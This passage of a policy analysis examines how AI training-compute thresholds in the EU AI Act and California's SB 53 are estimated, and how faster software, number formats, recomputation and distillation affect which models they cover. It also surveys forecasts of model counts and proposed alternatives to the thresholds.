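Providers can use any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A provider that reports 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP could have used up to 1.04 × 10²⁵ and still have made an acceptable estimate. If the reported figure is between about 0.77 and 1.43 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the model's actual compute could be above or below the 10²⁵ threshold. In Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of 33 models above the threshold, six have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is within that range.

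#### Two formulas and their weak points

The Commission describes two of the methods that outsiders use. Its formula for the hardware method includes "GPU utilisation", which the guidelines do not define. The right measure is model FLOP utilization (MFU), because recomputation does not count toward the total. A developer that instead reads executed operations from the chip's counters could overstate the total by a third. Monitoring software can show "GPU utilization" close to 100% when MFU is 40%, and a developer that used that figure would overstate the total by a factor of about 2.5.

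The Commission's examples assume 50% utilization. Llama 3.1 405B averaged 35% over all its chip-hours, so assuming 50% would have put Meta's estimate at the edge of the 30% margin. The error would be far larger for Beam, or any run with a lot of reinforcement learning. Developers know how many tokens their models processed, so they have little reason to rely on an assumed utilization rate.

The second method is to count operations. For large dense language models, the guidelines allow the usual approximation of 6 × parameters × tokens. They define a model as large if it has many more parameters than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in its input. This looks like a mistake, because every model meets that condition. Attention adds negligible compute when the model's *width* is much larger than one-twelfth of the sequence length.

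Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has a width of 16,384, and one-twelfth of a 131,072-token sequence is 10,923. These are close enough that attention adds about two-thirds to the operation count on sequences of that length, even if only half of the attention scores are counted. Under the guidelines' wording, the developer would instead compare 10,923 with the model's 405 billion parameters, and could leave attention out. This mistake hardly matters for models trained mostly on short sequences, but it could put the estimate for a run dominated by long ones well outside the 30% margin.

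The approximation also covers only dense models. Using all of DeepSeek-V3's parameters instead of only the active ones would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is far above the EU threshold. The correct figure is a third of the threshold.

### The price of reaching a threshold

At 40% of its BF16 peak, an H100 performs 396 trillion useful FLOP/s, so 10²⁵ FLOP take about 7.0 million H100-hours. If switching to FP8 made training 1.4 times as fast, slightly more than the 1.33 times that NVIDIA measured, the same number of operations would take 5.0 million H100-hours. The table uses an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour.

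| Threshold | Software | H100-hours | Cost | Time on 50,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | BF16 | 7.0 million | $14 million | 5.9 days |
| 10²⁵ | FP8, 1.4× as fast | 5.0 million | $10 million | 4.2 days |
| 10²⁶ | BF16 | 70 million | $140 million | 59 days |
| 10²⁶ | FP8, 1.4× as fast | 50 million | $100 million | 42 days |

The European Commission has estimated that a 10²⁵ FLOP model costs tens of millions. That fits these figures if utilization is somewhat below 40% or chips cost somewhat more than $2 an hour.

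New chips and software written for them further reduce the chip-hours needed to reach a threshold. On the GB300, three months of NVIDIA's software work on DeepSeek-V3 cut the total for 10²⁵ FLOP from 2.1 million to 1.7 million, which is about a quarter of what the H100 needs in the BF16 example.

Faster software doesn't change a model's legal status as long as the developer trains the same model on the same data. A run of 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP stays below the EU threshold whether it takes one week or two. But if the developer runs the chips for the original time, a 1.4× speedup raises the run to 1.12 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold.

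#### Limits on money and hardware

Faster software directly weakens any limit that a legislator sets in dollars, chips, chip-hours or rated FLOP/s. One example is the dollar limit in SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill initially covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations *and* cost more than $100 million at the average market price of cloud computing.

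On the assumptions above, a run just over 10²⁶ operations would have cost $140 million in BF16, so the bill would have covered it. In FP8 it would have cost $100.3 million. Another 1% from better kernels would have taken it below $100 million and out of the bill's scope, although the developer would have performed just as many operations and produced much the same model. Falling chip prices would have had the same effect. This may have been the intention, since a cost test spares developers with small budgets, but it also means the bill's reach would have shrunk every year without any decision to narrow it.

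Limits on hardware also become less effective as software gets faster. A developer with 10,000 H100s can perform 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days at 40% of the BF16 peak. Software that is 1.4 times as fast would raise that to 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a regulator would have to cut the number of chips by 29% to bring the total back to 3.1 × 10²⁵.

### Software choices that change the count

A training run that needs 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP without recomputation executes about 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP with full recomputation. The model stays below the EU threshold because the Commission does not count recomputation.

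California's position is less clear. The definition in SB 53 refers to the computing power used for training and does not mention recomputation. If executed operations count, a model that requires 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations would be over the threshold with full recomputation and under it without. A better attention kernel that freed enough memory to switch recomputation off would then bring the same model under the threshold. The sensible reading is to count required operations, as the EU does, but a developer close to the threshold would want written confirmation.

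Under the Commission's guidelines, every operation counts equally, whatever its precision. NVIDIA's 4-bit pretraining run for Nemotron 3 Ultra therefore counts as about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP (6 × 55 billion active parameters × 20 trillion tokens), the same as it would in BF16.

American export controls on AI chips have instead used a score that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations or 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and both give a score of about 15,800. That makes sense for hardware, because a manufacturer cannot avoid the limit by designing a chip around a different format.

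The same weighting would work badly for training runs because it would count a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one, and the measured loss gaps suggest it is worth much more. Even if a 4-bit run needs 45% more tokens to match BF16, each of its operations contributes about 70% as much to training as a 16-bit operation. Counting all operations equally is therefore more accurate, and it gives developers no reason to choose a format for its legal treatment.

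Those extra tokens do add to the count. If FP8 required 8% more tokens than BF16 to reach the same loss, a model that needs 0.95 × 10²⁵ FLOP in BF16 would need about 1.03 × 10²⁵ in FP8. Switching to FP8 would save the developer money but take the model over the threshold.

A few kinds of work fall outside the count. Article 51 refers only to floating-point operations, so it is unclear how it treats training in integer formats, whereas SB 53 counts integer operations too. Building the token table behind the latest GPT-2 speedrun record took almost no floating-point arithmetic. Such methods are rare in large runs today, but a threshold in FLOP gives developers a small incentive to look for more of them.

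### How many models will pass the thresholds

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts the number of released models above each threshold up to 2028. It starts from the total compute available for AI worldwide, which it assumes grows about 4.1× a year. It assigns 30–40% of this compute to training released models, then divides that share among large and small models in the proportions observed between 2017 and 2023. It repeats the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

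Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from the largest training run instead. It projects the size of that run from investment, chip price and speed, and training time, and estimates how many other models come close to it. The table gives median forecasts of the cumulative number of models, with Kumar and Manning's 90% intervals in brackets.

| End of | Above 10²⁵, Kumar and Manning | Above 10²⁶, Kumar and Manning | Above 10²⁶, Epoch AI |
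|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | about 30 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | – |
| 2029 | – | – | over 200 |

The two forecasts agree fairly well, but they are not independent, since both use Epoch AI's database of notable models. Epoch AI also gives a wide range for the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2030, from 61 if investment levels off to 528 if it booms.

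Both forecasts probably understate the number of models that the laws could cover. The database omits many smaller models, and neither forecast includes models that developers keep to themselves. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that the AI Act may cover those too. On the other hand, Kumar and Manning note that the EU would not regulate models available only elsewhere, such as in China.

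#### Do the forecasts allow for faster software?

Neither forecast has a separate term for kernels and compilers. Kumar and Manning combine two growth rates. The first is the historical growth of training compute, 6.3× a year. Training compute is a count of operations performed, so this rate already includes past throughput gains. The second, 3.4× a year, comes from the number of chips, their efficiency and the share of them used for AI, with no term for utilization. They give the second rate three times the weight of the first.

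Epoch AI assumes that utilization is between 20% and 60%, but does not assume that it rises. Its range for the growth of chip performance, 1.3× to 1.6× a year, allows for a move to 8-bit and 4-bit formats. These assumptions matter little, because Epoch AI's uncertainty about hardware efficiency and training time spans a factor of 3 to 10, compared with about 300 for investment in 2030.

If all developers trained models 1.4 times as fast and used the whole gain for larger runs, every run would grow by 1.4×. Compute grows 4.1× a year, so by a rough calculation this would bring the forecast forward by about three months. It would add roughly eight models above 10²⁶ FLOP to Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2027. Even a 2.5× gain, the most a run at 40% MFU could achieve in the same number format, would bring the forecast forward by only about eight months.

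### Does a count of operations still identify the right models?

The main objection to compute thresholds is that the capabilities achievable with 10²⁵ FLOP keep increasing. Epoch AI cites estimates that algorithms become between 1.8 and 5.3 times as efficient each year. If so, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on the threshold, took 1.5 × 10²³ to 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2026, with no contribution from better kernels.

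DeepSeek-V3 shows how a FLOP saving can bring a model below a compute threshold. Its training used only a third of the EU threshold, yet Sanderson and colleagues judge it at least as good as Llama 3.1 405B, which used nearly four times the threshold. They also tested algorithmic improvements that work at any scale and found a combined gain of up to 3.5× in very small models. They conclude that hardware restrictions can slow progress but cannot stop it, and the same reasoning applies to thresholds.

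Distillation creates a larger gap. Suppose a developer has a 400-billion-parameter model write 10 trillion tokens of text and trains a 10-billion-parameter model on them. Writing the text takes at least 2 × 400 billion × 10 trillion = 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training the small model takes another 6 × 10²³. The total of 8.6 × 10²⁴ is below the EU threshold, even if the large model was far above it, because the large model's training does not count. If the developer published the text, the compute for writing it would not count either, and the total would fall to 6 × 10²³.

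A finished model can also perform better by reasoning for longer before it answers. The extra operations happen after training, so neither the EU nor California counts them toward its threshold. Faster kernels matter more here because they make long reasoning cheaper for every user, which can indirectly increase what a model below the threshold can do in practice.

#### The case for a cheap first filter

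Kumar and Manning cite an argument by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler that compute works as an initial filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. Supporters of thresholds do not claim that the number of operations in training measures how dangerous a model is, but compute correlates with capability and is easier to quantify than most other inputs to AI development. The EU's legislators took a similar view. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

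Timing strongly supports this argument, because a developer can estimate a run's operations before it starts, but nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. SB 53 uses this by covering developers that have "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes.

Some mistakes by a compute threshold are acceptable if someone can correct them later. In the EU, a provider can argue that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk class, and the Commission can add a model that is below 10²⁵ FLOP. The criteria for adding a model, listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*, include the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data. The Commission could therefore have considered DeepSeek-V3 for the class despite its low FLOP count.

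California has no such correction. Supporters of SB 53 narrowed the bill in the legislature to exclude models below the compute threshold, according to a California Assembly committee analysis (2025). The objection about efficient models is therefore much more serious for California than for the EU. However, California's threshold is ten times as high as the EU's, which suggests that its legislators only wanted to reach the very largest developers.

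Faster software adds to the AI Office's workload, because cheaper operations bring more developers over the compute threshold and the office has to supervise all of them. It doesn't make the threshold less accurate, since a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is just as capable if the training cost less.

### Proposed repairs

France and Germany want a higher EU threshold to ease the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supports a revision, and a way for providers to rebut the classification. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and a review was among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, however, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory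 threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update.

The Act gives little guidance on whether to raise or lower the threshold. Article 51 lists "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as reasons to amend it, but these can justify opposite changes. Better algorithms make smaller runs more capable, which is a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to cover models above a fixed level of capability. More efficient hardware lets more developers pass the threshold, which is a reason to raise it if the aim is to supervise only the leading developers. Recital 111 fits the second aim better, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

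#### Indexing to the largest run

A regulator could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning estimate that this would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a range of about 6 to 35. If every developer gained the same throughput, the threshold would rise with the largest run, so the regulator's workload would stay manageable.

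The drawback of indexing is that the threshold can rise without models becoming any less dangerous. The largest run in Epoch AI's mid-2025 list is Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so an indexed threshold would be a tenth of that, or 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Only six of the 25 models in the list with a numerical estimate reach it. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B would no longer be covered, although their capabilities have not changed. An indexed threshold also depends on the compute used in the largest run, which the developer may not disclose. If outsiders overestimated it by a factor of 2, the threshold would be twice as high as it should be.

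#### Effective compute

A threshold set in effective compute would account for FLOP savings directly and need no adjustment for kernel gains. But the multiplier for algorithmic efficiency is very uncertain. Its range of 1.8× to 5.3× a year compounds to between 6× and 149× over three years. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP could then have an effective compute anywhere from 5.8 × 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁷, and no court could enforce a limit that open to dispute. Effective compute is better suited to a regulator's periodic review, where a rough estimate is enough to decide whether the fixed threshold needs to change.

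#### Capability tests

Regulators can test what a model can do without knowing how its developer trained it. The EU already allows this, since compute is only one way to establish high-impact capabilities. But tests come late, and according to Recital 111, the full range of a model's capabilities may become clear only after its release. Test scores are also noisy. Agrusa and colleagues got clearly different scores from repeated runs of a single recipe. If the law set a pass mark on a single benchmark, whether a model close to that mark passed would depend partly on luck. Tests work better as a second stage for models that a compute threshold has already selected.

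#### Revenue tests

SB 53 uses revenue as a second condition. A company's revenue doesn't depend on its kernels, its number formats or how it counts recomputation, and its accountants already calculate it. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that most of the law's duties apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Legislators had first set this limit at $100 million.

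A company's revenue is a poor guide to what its model can do, though. At 50 million chip-hours and $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $100 million, which a start-up with wealthy investors can afford before it has sold anything. Without revenue, the start-up would have only the lighter duties under California's law. Each improvement in throughput makes this more likely by lowering the sum such a company has to raise.

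The same committee analysis shows that legislators also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a developer by regulation. The California Department of Technology must now assess the law every year, but its assessments do not change the threshold. California would presumably need a new law to do that, whereas the Commission needs only a delegated act to change its own.
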